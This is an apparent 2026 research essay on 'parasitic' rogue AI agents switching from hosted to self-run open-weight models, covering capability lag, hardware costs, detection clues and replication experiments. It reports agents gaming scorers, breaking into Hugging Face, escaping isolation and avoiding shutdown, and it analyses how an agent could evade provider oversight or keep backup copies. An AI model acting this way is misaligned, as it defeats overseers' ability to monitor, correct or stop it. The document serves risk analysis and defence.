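The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many AI tests into a single score. By that measure, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. Closed models improve in jumps, so an open-weight model can match the best closed model of four months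 ago and still trail the current best by more than four months of average progress.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. A parasitic AI that hastily set up a model on a stranger's machine could have the same problem, so the private figure is probably the better guide for it.

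Hacking ability is more directly relevant. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, was released in June and did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

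AISI gives the long exercise less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. A parasitic AI would need both and would have nobody to help it when it got stuck, so the seven-month figure fits its situation better than the four-month one.

Later results do not show the lag shrinking further. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model on its index of hacking ability.

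### Models that fit on one GPU

All these figures are for the best open-weight models, and very few captured machines could run one. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At one byte per parameter, it would need ten 80 GB data-centre GPUs just to hold them. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 18 even if compressed to half a byte per parameter. In practice, both would need more memory for the text they are processing.

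Models small enough for one GPU are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 matched the best closed models of six to twelve months earlier. It added that the lag in real use might be longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

Epoch AI's scores for 2026 allow a rough update, which puts the lag at ten to eleven months. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9. The best closed models passed that score between 31 March and 16 April 2025. The estimate is loose because the model's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151.

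| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 155.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open, many GPUs) | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (35 billion parameters) | February 2026 | 144.9 |

On these scores, an agent that switched from Opus 4.6 to Kimi K2.6 would lose less than 4 points. If it had only one GPU and switched to a model like the small Qwen, it would lose more than 10 points, or about nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The second case is much more likely for a parasitic AI on a captured machine.

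Forecasts differ on how soon one GPU will be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it on their own replication tests by the end of 2026. Osman, a speaker at a conference covered by AI Engineer (2026), predicted that equivalent ability would fit on a 32 GB card within about 18 months, or roughly by the end of 2027, and called that estimate conservative.

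### Moving the weights and paying for the machine

File size is where the two forms differ most. The weights that Air and colleagues had their agents install, those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, come to about 119 GB, more than two million times the size of an agent's 50 KB of identity files. The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection:

119 GB × 8 = 952 gigabits, and 952 gigabits ÷ 10 megabits per second = 95,200 seconds, or about 26 hours.

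| What moves | Size | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity files | 50 KB | 0.04 seconds | Almost instant | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 12 hours | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 26 hours | 16 minutes | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 GB | 7 days | 1 hour 39 minutes | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB | 13 days | 3 hours 7 minutes | 18 |

The sizes for Qwen3.6-27B (two bytes per parameter), GLM-5.2 (one byte) and Kimi K3 (half a byte) are calculated from their parameter counts. Real files may be larger or smaller.

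Between servers with fast connections, the transfer causes little delay. Sixteen minutes is well within the 30 to 60 minutes that a whole replication took in the Palisade experiments. A slow connection matters mainly if a copy has to upload its weights from somebody's home or office, and an agent can avoid the upload by downloading the weights from a public site straight to the new machine.

Paying for the hardware is harder. Air and colleagues give cloud prices of $5 to $8 an hour for the two H100 GPUs that ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and $1 to $2 for the single A100 that ran the smaller Qwen models. A week would cost $840 to $1,344 on the two H100s and $168 to $336 on the A100. The agent whose owner reported earnings of about $200 in a week could have rented an A100 at the lowest price, with about $30 left over.

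Running one of the best open-weight models costs far more. Ten H100s, at the same price per GPU, would cost $25 to $40 an hour. AISI estimated that one of its long hacking runs, which used up to 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's advertised price. An agent that rented ten H100s to run GLM-5.2 itself would have to process 100 million tokens in less than two hours to match that price. The same run would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

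Many copies sharing one model could keep the GPUs busier and lower the cost per copy, as the copies of the Toronto worm did. But for a single agent that pays for its own computing, borrowing a model is much cheaper. On a captured machine the owner pays, so the machine's rental price roughly indicates how much the owner is losing and therefore how likely they are to investigate.

### How many machines could run a model

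There seems to be no public count of poorly secured GPU servers reachable from the internet. Air and colleagues expect the number of possible targets to grow as capable models shrink and more companies install GPUs. Their two successful smaller models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have fewer than 40 billion parameters, Epoch AI's limit for a high-end gaming card. Once small models are good enough, the targets could include many home computers as well as data-centre machines. But home computers are switched off more often, and an owner is likely to notice when a game runs badly.

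Model servers that their owners have left open to the internet are easier to count. Michael Clark puts the number at roughly 175,000, but one can't tell from that figure how many could run a capable model. A single GPU like those in the Toronto experiments could perhaps support six to twelve copies of the worm. If one server in a hundred has such a GPU, those 1,750 servers could support about 10,000 to 21,000 copies. If only one in a thousand does, the total is about 1,000 to 2,100. These fractions are guesses, and the servers' owners would be using some of the capacity themselves.

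This supply of exposed servers mostly helps an agent that stays dependent. To install its own model on one, an agent would need control of the machine, which strangers don't normally get through an open model server. If the owner sets a password, a dependent agent can look for another server without losing a model that took hours to transfer. It gets much of the benefit of switching to its own model with almost none of the drawbacks, but only while such servers stay open and run good models.

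### Whether anyone would notice

Experts who spoke to Live Science about the Palisade study saw the size of modern models as the main practical obstacle to replication. They argued that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too many resources. These are good arguments against a frontier model copying itself, but a parasitic AI making the switch can choose a much smaller model.

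Air and colleagues accept that replication leaves traces, including large transfers, unusual GPU activity and new programs for serving models, but they doubt that defenders would reliably recognise them. Their agents moved the weights in several ways and configured each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Large transfers and GPU servers are also routine in AI work.

A 119 GB transfer would stand out on an office network where nobody works with AI models, but such a network is also unlikely to contain the GPUs that the agent needs. The machines that can run a large model mostly belong to people who move large models around. The Palisade argument about transfers therefore seems the stronger of the two, at least for servers that people already use for AI.

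GPU memory use is probably a better clue to a parasitic AI than the transfer of the model's weights. The transfer takes only 16 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, but the weights stay in memory for as long as the model is running. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would take up about three-quarters of the memory on two 80 GB GPUs, so anyone trying to run a large job there would soon find that it didn't fit. An agent could go unnoticed for longer on unused GPUs, but GPUs this expensive are probably not often idle.

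A dependent agent produces much less traffic than downloading a model would. At about four characters per token, 100 million tokens of text come to 400 MB, roughly a three-hundredth of the size of the Qwen weights. But all of that text goes to a provider that could read it. Switching ends that exposure but makes the agent easier for the machine's owner to spot. The agent gains from this only if providers watch more closely than owners do, and nobody seems to have compared them.

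### A fixed standard or a moving one

How much the lag matters depends on what the agent needs its model for. If closed models first reach some level of ability at time T, and open-weight models follow after a lag L, then an open-weight model will do for any task with a fixed standard from

T + L

onwards. The lag only delays the switch. If the agent instead has to keep up with rivals or defenders who use the latest closed models, it is always behind by L, however good open-weight models become.

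Open-weight models have been reaching fixed levels of performance quickly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on programming, research and other agent tasks, and found that Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance also falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If hardware costs followed the same trend, the $40 an hour at the top of the range for ten H100s would become $4 to $8 within a year. Hardware costs would probably fall more slowly, because part of the price drop comes from economic forces such as competition, which do not reduce the number of GPUs a model needs.

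Matching the best closed models has been much harder. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4's release, with a score of 51 on a widely used index. By then Claude Fable 5, a closed model, had reached 60. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed-model company makes an advance, others work out how to copy it, and the gap closes until the next advance. They find that each gap has closed about twice as fast as the one before.

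*How far behind are open models* finds instead that the gap has grown since January 2025. The results are compatible, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with the first closed model of each period, and by then that model's successors may be well ahead. They also report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their tests, but that they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. So equal test scores may not mean much for an agent that has to work alone for weeks.

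Installing a model and starting a new copy gets no harder when better models appear. In the Palisade experiments, Opus 4.5 seldom managed it and Opus 4.6 usually did, so the task requires roughly the capability of the best closed models of early 2026.

Breaking into machines is less clear-cut, because defenders can use stronger models to find and repair flaws first. AISI treats the open-weight lag as time for them to do this. But repairs take time to reach users. A report of 29 October 2026, listed by Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A model several months behind the frontier can therefore still be fast enough to attack people who are slow to update.

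Earning money is closer to a contest, as the critic of rogue-AI forecasts argued, so the lag would continue to put an agent that supports itself by freelancing at a disadvantage.

One commenter on *How far behind are open models* argued that a model becomes useful enough at certain levels of ability, whether or not a better one exists. The commenter sometimes chose Qwen3.6-27B for programming despite having access to Opus 4.6. This example applies poorly to a parasitic AI, because the commenter liked the smaller model partly for needing close supervision and thought frontier models were clearly better at working unsupervised.

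### A forecast from early 2026

In an online discussion in early 2026, a participant who ran an OpenClaw agent said that such agents needed a frontier model, then Opus 4.6, to be at all effective. The participant expected open-weight models to do everything Opus 4.6 could within six to nine months, which is between September and December 2026 if counted from March. These models would still trail the newest closed models, but they would be good enough to operate a computer on their own, and anyone could remove their refusals and run them anywhere.

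The forecast came true early on short hacking tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June. On the longer exercise, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5. GLM-5.3 came out by late August. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months runs from that release, GLM-5.3 had the hacking ability of the best closed models of January or February, about when Opus 4.6 appeared. The eight-to-ten-month lag on private tests would put a match with Opus 4.6 between October and December. The forecast looks about right for the best open-weight models, though their success at long unsupervised work is still in doubt.

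The participant was less accurate about where such models could run. GLM-5.2 needs about ten data-centre GPUs, or five if compressed to half a byte per parameter. If models that fit on one GPU remain ten to eleven months behind, they would match Opus 4.6 around the start of 2027. Models that fit on a 32 GB card could take most of another year, by Osman's estimate. In late 2026, a parasitic AI could borrow an open-weight model about as good as the one the participant had in mind, but it would have trouble finding a machine to run its own copy on.

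## Whether an agent would try to switch, and whether its goals would survive

In nearly all the replication experiments so far, the researchers told the agent to replicate. A parasitic AI that nobody has told to switch models would have to come up with the idea itself, act on it, and accept that a different model would follow its instructions afterwards.

### Copying without being told to

In December 2025, AISI reported no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made the stronger claim that no model in the tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour".

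These statements cover models released up to October 2025, and the testing behind them was not designed to settle the question. AISI's replication tasks measure ability. AISI also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for unprompted misbehaviour, but the misbehaviour it was looking for was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It found none, though a few models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests.

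Researchers in Shanghai have tested propensity more directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a test that gives an agent an ordinary maintenance job without mentioning replication. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind AgentWorm, ran tests of this kind on 21 models in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They cite a 2026 edition of the laboratory's report, by Liu and colleagues, to support their view that ability tests alone cannot measure the risk.

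Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of machines that it had permission to manage. In the first setting, the service was overloaded and the agent had to bring the load back to normal. The standard remedy is to add copies of the service, so the researchers counted the trials in which an agent added more than it needed. In the second, an automated process was shutting down copies to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. The process could also remove any new copies in the same group, so the solution was to set up a separate group that the process couldn't remove copies from. Each model had ten trials in each setting.

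| Model | Too many copies, overload | Too many copies, shutdowns | Set up a separate group, shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32b (reasoning off) | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |

The last column is the most relevant to a parasitic AI, because an agent moving its service away from the process shutting it down is similar to an agent escaping a provider cutoff. Several models moved their service without anyone suggesting it.

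The paper emphasises that threats can bring out aggressive copying in models that were restrained before. This happened with both Claude models, but the overall pattern is mixed. Of the 13 model configurations in the paper's main results, five made too many copies more often under threat, seven did so less often and one never did. Some of the decreases may not reflect restraint. Qwen-2.5-72b launched at least one copy in eight of its ten trials under threat, yet the paper's total for those trials is zero, perhaps because the cluster had already removed the copies. The samples are also small, so a model that never made too many copies in ten trials could still do so about 26% of the time.

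Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a threat could override a prohibition. They repeated the overload task with four models and forbade them to consume any cluster resources. Under the ban, o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials, down from 90%. When the instructions added that failure would lead to the agent's shutdown and replacement, the share rose to 30%, a difference of one trial out of ten. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly with the ban. In their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but Claude Sonnet 4 still added copies in every trial, though never more than the task needed.

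These results show that agents will copy themselves as a means to an assigned end, which is all the argument from instrumental convergence requires. They aren't evidence that the agents wanted to multiply, since the agents had a job to do and were authorized to add copies. The study didn't test switching to another model. The closed models ran on their providers' servers throughout, so their copies depended on those providers as much as the originals did.

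### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it trained the research model for abilities including persistence and collaboration between agents.

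Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels closely. OpenAI likewise calls the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the test.

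No agent in the projects that the two reports describe tried to run a model of its own. The agents gained administrator-level control of machines at a company that hosts open-weight models, which gave them some of what they would have needed. But they had little reason to try, because OpenAI was already supplying a strong model, and a weaker one of their own would not have improved their scores.

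No one looked specifically for such an attempt, either. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including deceiving humans and tampering with records, but installing a model was not among them. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and the agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Even if a dedicated search of 1,300 independent agents had found no attempts, the true rate could still be about one in 430, so a lineage of 1,000 copies might include two or three that would try. And the agents at OpenAI weren't independent, since they shared a model and influenced one another.

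The incident is more informative about how agents treat interruption. Some agreed to experiments that could end their own runs, because the results might help the others. Agents with a strong drive to keep running would not have done that. But the agents looking for volunteers mostly approached those with little computing budget left, and some volunteers believed they had already failed, so the sacrifice was often small. One agent with a large budget hesitated before it agreed.

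The agents persistently protected what their work depended on. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that OpenAI staff responding to an outage wiped an earlier message board without knowing it existed, and that within two days agents had found another way to communicate. When unexplained resets began erasing recent work, some agents apparently started saving backups of their notes on the board. But when Hugging Face shut them out, one agent considered creating a new credential but decided to wait, and another just told the rest that the old one no longer worked.

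An agent that loses its model cannot improvise a replacement in this way, so it would have to prepare beforehand. The backups show that agents can prepare for an interruption, although they saved only text.

OpenAI's response also shows what a provider can do while agents still depend on it. These agents had no other model to fall back on. By 23 July, OpenAI had received reports that all work involving the research model's family had been shut down, although it found and stopped another version six days later.

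### What a copy keeps when its model changes

A copy that switches to a new model can keep its identity files, notes, credentials and harness, because they are all stored outside the old model. It loses the old model's skill and trained dispositions, such as how readily it refuses, how long it persists and how it interprets a vague instruction.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much of one agent's work another can continue from written notes. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent treated the notes as a predecessor's findings, skipped a check already recorded as done, and then coordinated hundreds of other agents. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The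 work therefore continued after a change of model, but OpenAI had built both models, so their dispositions may have been similar.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. This is only an impression, but it suggests that a parasitic AI's notes could pass on some of its aims, as well as its knowledge, to a model that reads them.

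The Shanghai experiments are better evidence on dispositions because every model had the same instructions and much the same simple harness. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both fixed the overload in all ten trials, but Qwen created an average of 6.6 new copies per trial and Claude created two. Under threat, Claude made too many copies and Qwen did not. An agent that switched from one of these models to the other would therefore behave quite differently under the same instructions, and the difference would depend on the situation. AgentWorm's success rate also depended heavily on the model that read its text.

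A specific instruction, such as paying a share of earnings into a particular account, would probably survive a change of model better than a general one, such as being cautious with strangers. The new model can follow the first literally but has to interpret the second. Skill is harder to replace, because a weaker model may interpret the goal correctly and still lose track of it during a long task.

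An agent that holds its model's weights can recover old dispositions by training the new model on records of how the old one behaved. The persona in *Persona self replication experiment* used fine-tuning to move itself to other models, though its copy on the open-weight model was less faithful.

### The GPT-4o personas

The chatbot personas that spread in 2025 offer a rough natural test of whether text alone can preserve a character. They appeared mainly in conversations with GPT-4o, often used mystical language about spirals, and encouraged people to share passages that would bring out the same character in other chats. Like a parasitic AI, they depended on a model that somebody else controlled, although they needed people to spread the text. OpenAI then retired GPT-4o, which had the same effect as a provider cutting off access. The character should have reappeared in other models if the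 shared passages preserved it, but faded if it came mainly from GPT-4o's training.

The parasitic persona seems to have faded. In an online discussion in 2026, one participant said that new cases had largely stopped appearing at scale when GPT-4o was retired. The participant concluded that the persona had only ever been a set of simple habits produced by training, not a personality that could move between models. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk estimated that posts involving such personas had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Someone who had been tracking individual cases found about half still active in December.

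These observations are weak evidence. The moderator had not analysed any data, and the count of active cases measures whether old cases lasted, not whether new ones appeared. Another participant asked whether the decline had coincided with the model's retirement, but nobody seems to have produced the dated figures needed to answer. Public interest may also have declined. One sceptic thought the demand for alarming stories about chatbots had always exceeded the supply of real cases.

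Even a well-documented collapse would not show that a character cannot survive on an open-weight model, because few of these personas had a chance to move to one. The essay that began the discussion called it fortunate that GPT-4o was a closed model that its owner could switch off, and noted that most of the people involved lacked the skill to fine-tune an open model or even connect to one through an API. It expected personas on more capable models to be better at making the move, for instance by writing the fine-tuning scripts themselves. There seem to be no figures on personas that users moved to open-weight models.

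Unlike these personas, a parasitic AI would have a harness, so it could install a model without relying on a user's skill. Its goal would also be written down, whereas much of what users recognised in a persona was tone and manner, which depend heavily on training. The GPT-4o case is therefore a harder test of continuity than most parasitic AIs would face, but an AI whose aims come more from its model's character than from its files could have similar difficulty.

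### Why a planning agent might decline

An agent that plans has to consider whether its successor would still pursue its goal. Suppose it has a chance c of being cut off if it stays with its provider, and a chance d of being found and removed if it runs its own model. The new model follows the goal faithfully with probability q and is k times as effective as the old one. If an unfaithful successor is worth nothing to the agent, replacing itself makes sense only when

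(1 − d) · q · k > 1 − c.

If c is 50%, d is 10% and k is 0.7 (all invented figures), the agent should switch only if it is at least 79% confident that the new model will be faithful. If c, the chance of a cutoff, is instead 20%, the agent should stay even if it is certain the new model will be faithful, although it knows it might lose everything by staying.

But the agent could keep running as it is and install a second copy on an open-weight model. If the original has a 20% chance of being cut off, a copy with only an even chance of being faithful would raise the expected value from 0.80 to about 0.86, counting only what the copy achieves if the cutoff happens. A planning agent should refuse this only if the copy would use up resources the agent needs, attract attention, or become a rival with different aims. The agent could also test the new model on its instructions first. Doubts about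 continuity are therefore a good reason not to switch completely, but a weaker reason not to keep a backup.

Staying with a provider does not preserve the agent's dispositions indefinitely either. Providers retire models, as happened with GPT-4o, and the agent then has to move to one that is still available. Nobody can retire a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. An agent that cares about continuity may therefore prefer to switch once, to an open model it can test in advance, rather than switch each time a provider retires a model. An agent that identifies with a particular closed model is an exception, because it cannot take that model with it.

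Selection involves no such calculation. A copy that switches and forgets its original purpose still succeeds if it keeps producing copies. AgentWorm's asymptomatic carriers, which passed on a worm they would not obey, came close to this. The writer on personas similarly argued that a persona might sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that selection favours because it spreads aggressively.

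After many changes of model, the parts of the text most likely to survive are those that get almost any model to copy the text and look for another machine. The original scam or message helps the lineage survive only if it brings in money or access. Otherwise, an edit could remove it or a new model could ignore it, and the copies would keep spreading without it.

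## Whether parasitic AI gives early warning of independent rogue AI

A parasitic AI might do limited damage while showing people what a more dangerous independent AI could do later. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that agents should be able to copy a few text files before they can steal a model's weights, because copying the files takes much less sophistication. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which make people lose money and time without endangering civilisation, and suggests that such agents may "serve as a rehearsal for the larger threats". Defenders would face, for the first time, a replicator whose individual copies can plan and change tactics.

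Parasitic AI gives a useful warning only if it appears before independent rogue AI and somebody notices it. The people who could prepare must also take the warning seriously and have enough time to act before the independent form appears.

Some evidence supports the expected order, in which parasitic AI comes before independent rogue AI. In UK AISI's 2025 tests, leading models were weak at replicating onto new machines. Replication is easier for a parasitic AI because it only has to install text. Laboratory demonstrations have also come in roughly this order. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues showed that a self-copying prompt could spread between applications built on language models. By the end of that year, the Fudan group had reported models copying themselves onto a machine they could already use. Zhang and colleagues described their OpenClaw worm in March 2026, two months before Air and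 colleagues showed agents breaking into a machine and installing a model there. But these dates partly reflect what researchers chose to build.

### What defenders would lose

*Personality Self-Replicators* recommended that three kinds of company plan for an outbreak. Hosting companies would look for servers that often call model providers, and watch those for dangerous behaviour. Model providers would work out how to recognise and block requests from self-copying agents. Payment services would look for agents among their customers and decide when to demand stricter proof of identity. The switch to a self-run model would affect these measures differently.

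| Who could act | While the agent borrows a model | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Refuse service, search past records | Nothing |
| Owner of a stolen key | Cancel the key | Nothing |
| Hosting company | Look for frequent calls to providers, shut down the server | Look for unexpected model servers, shut them down |
| Payment service | Freeze funds, demand identification | The same if the agent rents machines, nothing if it captures them |
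| Owner of a captured machine | Remove the agent | The same |
| Internet provider | Warn the customer, restrict the connection | The same |

If a parasitic AI switched to a model of its own, providers would lose evidence about it as well as control over it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests, which the company discovered by reviewing stored transcripts. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A provider that kept such records could search for a parasitic AI in a similar way, then count its copies and read their instructions,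 but no company would have these records for an agent that ran its own model.

Even with good records, a provider would have trouble telling which agents to block. eggsyntax expected the line between acceptable and unacceptable agents to be hard to draw. One reader of the essay suggested looking for programs that call several models in quick succession, use throwaway email addresses and create accounts automatically, but noted that other programs, such as bots that post fake product reviews, do these things too.

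Measures that work on machines and connections would still be available after the switch. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Anthropic's researchers suggest that internet providers notify customers of an infection and limit them to a short list of safe websites. Providers did this very effectively against Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. The researchers also point to a British law that bans easily guessed default passwords on such devices. Neither measure depends on knowing whose model the agent uses, so defenders could practise them on parasitic AI and use them again after the switch.

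In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark suggested that people might need to release their own AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. When a reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* made a similar proposal, eggsyntax doubted that it would work. The body recognises its own immune cells and gives them privileges that germs lack, but defensive agents would have no such advantage by default. They would also have to spend effort on being useful, which hostile agents would not, and they might mutate into something harmful.

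### Releases that skip the parasitic stage

Parasitic AI may not appear before independent rogue AI, because a person can release a worm that, like the Toronto worm, carries its own model from the start. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release as a separate danger from an agent that replicates on its own initiative, and they think it faces fewer obstacles. Criminals and state-backed groups already use self-spreading malware. All the models that completed the full replication in the Palisade experiments are public, as are the harnesses they used. One participant in an online discussion of the Toronto worm thought many people were probably already trying to build an intelligent worm to mine cryptocurrency on stolen machines.

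Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that a real AI botnet (a network of hijacked devices) might put only a small coordinating program on each device, which would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. Most copies would then presumably depend on a model that ran elsewhere but belonged to the botnet. Model providers would get no warning from such a botnet because it would never send them a request.

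A worm that carries its own model weights might itself spread slowly enough to give some warning. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian article on Anthropic's October 2026 study, reports that making each new copy on household devices could take days. It compares this with Kimwolf, an existing botnet that has infected more than two million devices. If every copy made another every five days, a worm starting from one device would need 21 doublings, or about 15 weeks, to reach that size. On GPU servers, where the Palisade agents replicated within an hour, defenders would have far less time.

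A worm that a person released would show that independent replication works outside a laboratory, but it would be no evidence that an agent would seek independence without instructions. A parasitic AI that began installing models unprompted would provide that evidence.

### Parasites that nobody notices

*Personality Self-Replicators* says the first challenge in shutting down an agent is noticing it. Agents have already been active on public websites for some time before outsiders found them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used a German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. After a report revealed this, volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Much of what they found lacks independent confirmation, and they could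 not tell who was running most of the agents. The volunteers searched for odd names and phrases that the agents reused. A parasitic AI that kept its notes in private files would leave them much less to search for.

Models could also become much better at hiding their actions within six to twelve months, according to David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic. He also says that companies have never made some incidents public. Both claims come from Denar's Macedonian article *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*.

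However, defenders only have to notice one lineage to get a warning. Suppose each lineage has a 5% chance of attracting attention in any month. Over ten months, a single lineage would do so with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If ten lineages each had an independent chance of being noticed, the probability that somebody would notice at least one would be over 99%. The real monthly chance of noticing a lineage is unknown, but a warning is much more likely if parasitic AIs are common than if there are only one or two.

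People would tend to notice the lineages that were worst at hiding. One reader of the essay thought it better to see ineffective replicators first than to face an effective one with no experience. That seems right, though defenders who studied only clumsy parasites could underestimate the ones that stayed hidden.

### How much time the warning would leave

The open-weight lag gives a rough upper limit on the warning. Suppose that closed models become able to run a parasitic AI at some date, and that open-weight models can do the same work L months later. If it takes d months after the first date for a parasitic AI to appear and for somebody to notice it, the time left to prepare is

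W = L − d.

The participant who ran an OpenClaw agent in early 2026 thought that such agents needed Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. If so, the period began then. A lag of four to seven months, as on hacking tests, would put its end between June and September 2026. A lag of eight to ten months, as on private tests, would put it between October and December, and a lag of ten to eleven months, as for models that fit on one GPU, would put it in December or January 2027.

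Nobody seems to have reported a parasitic AI outside a laboratory by mid-November 2026, which makes d more than nine months. Most of the possible warning period had passed by then. If someone had discovered the first one that week, defenders would have had at most about two months before an open-weight model of the same standard could run on a single GPU.

The estimate is too pessimistic if the lag is longer for unsupervised work than for tests, if agents are slow to find GPU machines, or if they never try to install a model. It is too optimistic if people release a worm with its own model before any parasitic AI appears.

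The lag would still have some value after both parasitic and independent AIs existed. A parasitic AI can use the newest closed model, so its behaviour would show defenders what an independent AI might be able to do several months later. Defenders would get another preview with each new generation of closed models, as long as someone was monitoring the parasitic AIs.

### Whether people would act on a warning

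People may see a warning and do little about it. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* reports that Joshua Saxe, who led the development of Meta's AI security effort, worries that security professionals are not taking such risks seriously enough. Engadget suggests that Anthropic may have published its study as marketing, shortly before a planned sale of shares. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models for AI laboratories and governments, thought it more likely that AI companies worry about one another's recklessness. One participant in the online discussion of the Toronto worm said that most people felt able to dismiss the security breaches of 2026 as publicity stunts or badly run tests because nobody had been hurt or lost a great deal of money.

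A parasitic AI that caused only mild harm could get the same reaction. Some readers of *Personality Self-Replicators* therefore discussed whether a worse outbreak would be more useful. One thought that rogue replicators would improve humanity's chances of survival by making it obvious that AI systems can act for themselves. This reader also argued that it was important not to have good defences at first, so that the public would be as alarmed as the situation deserved.

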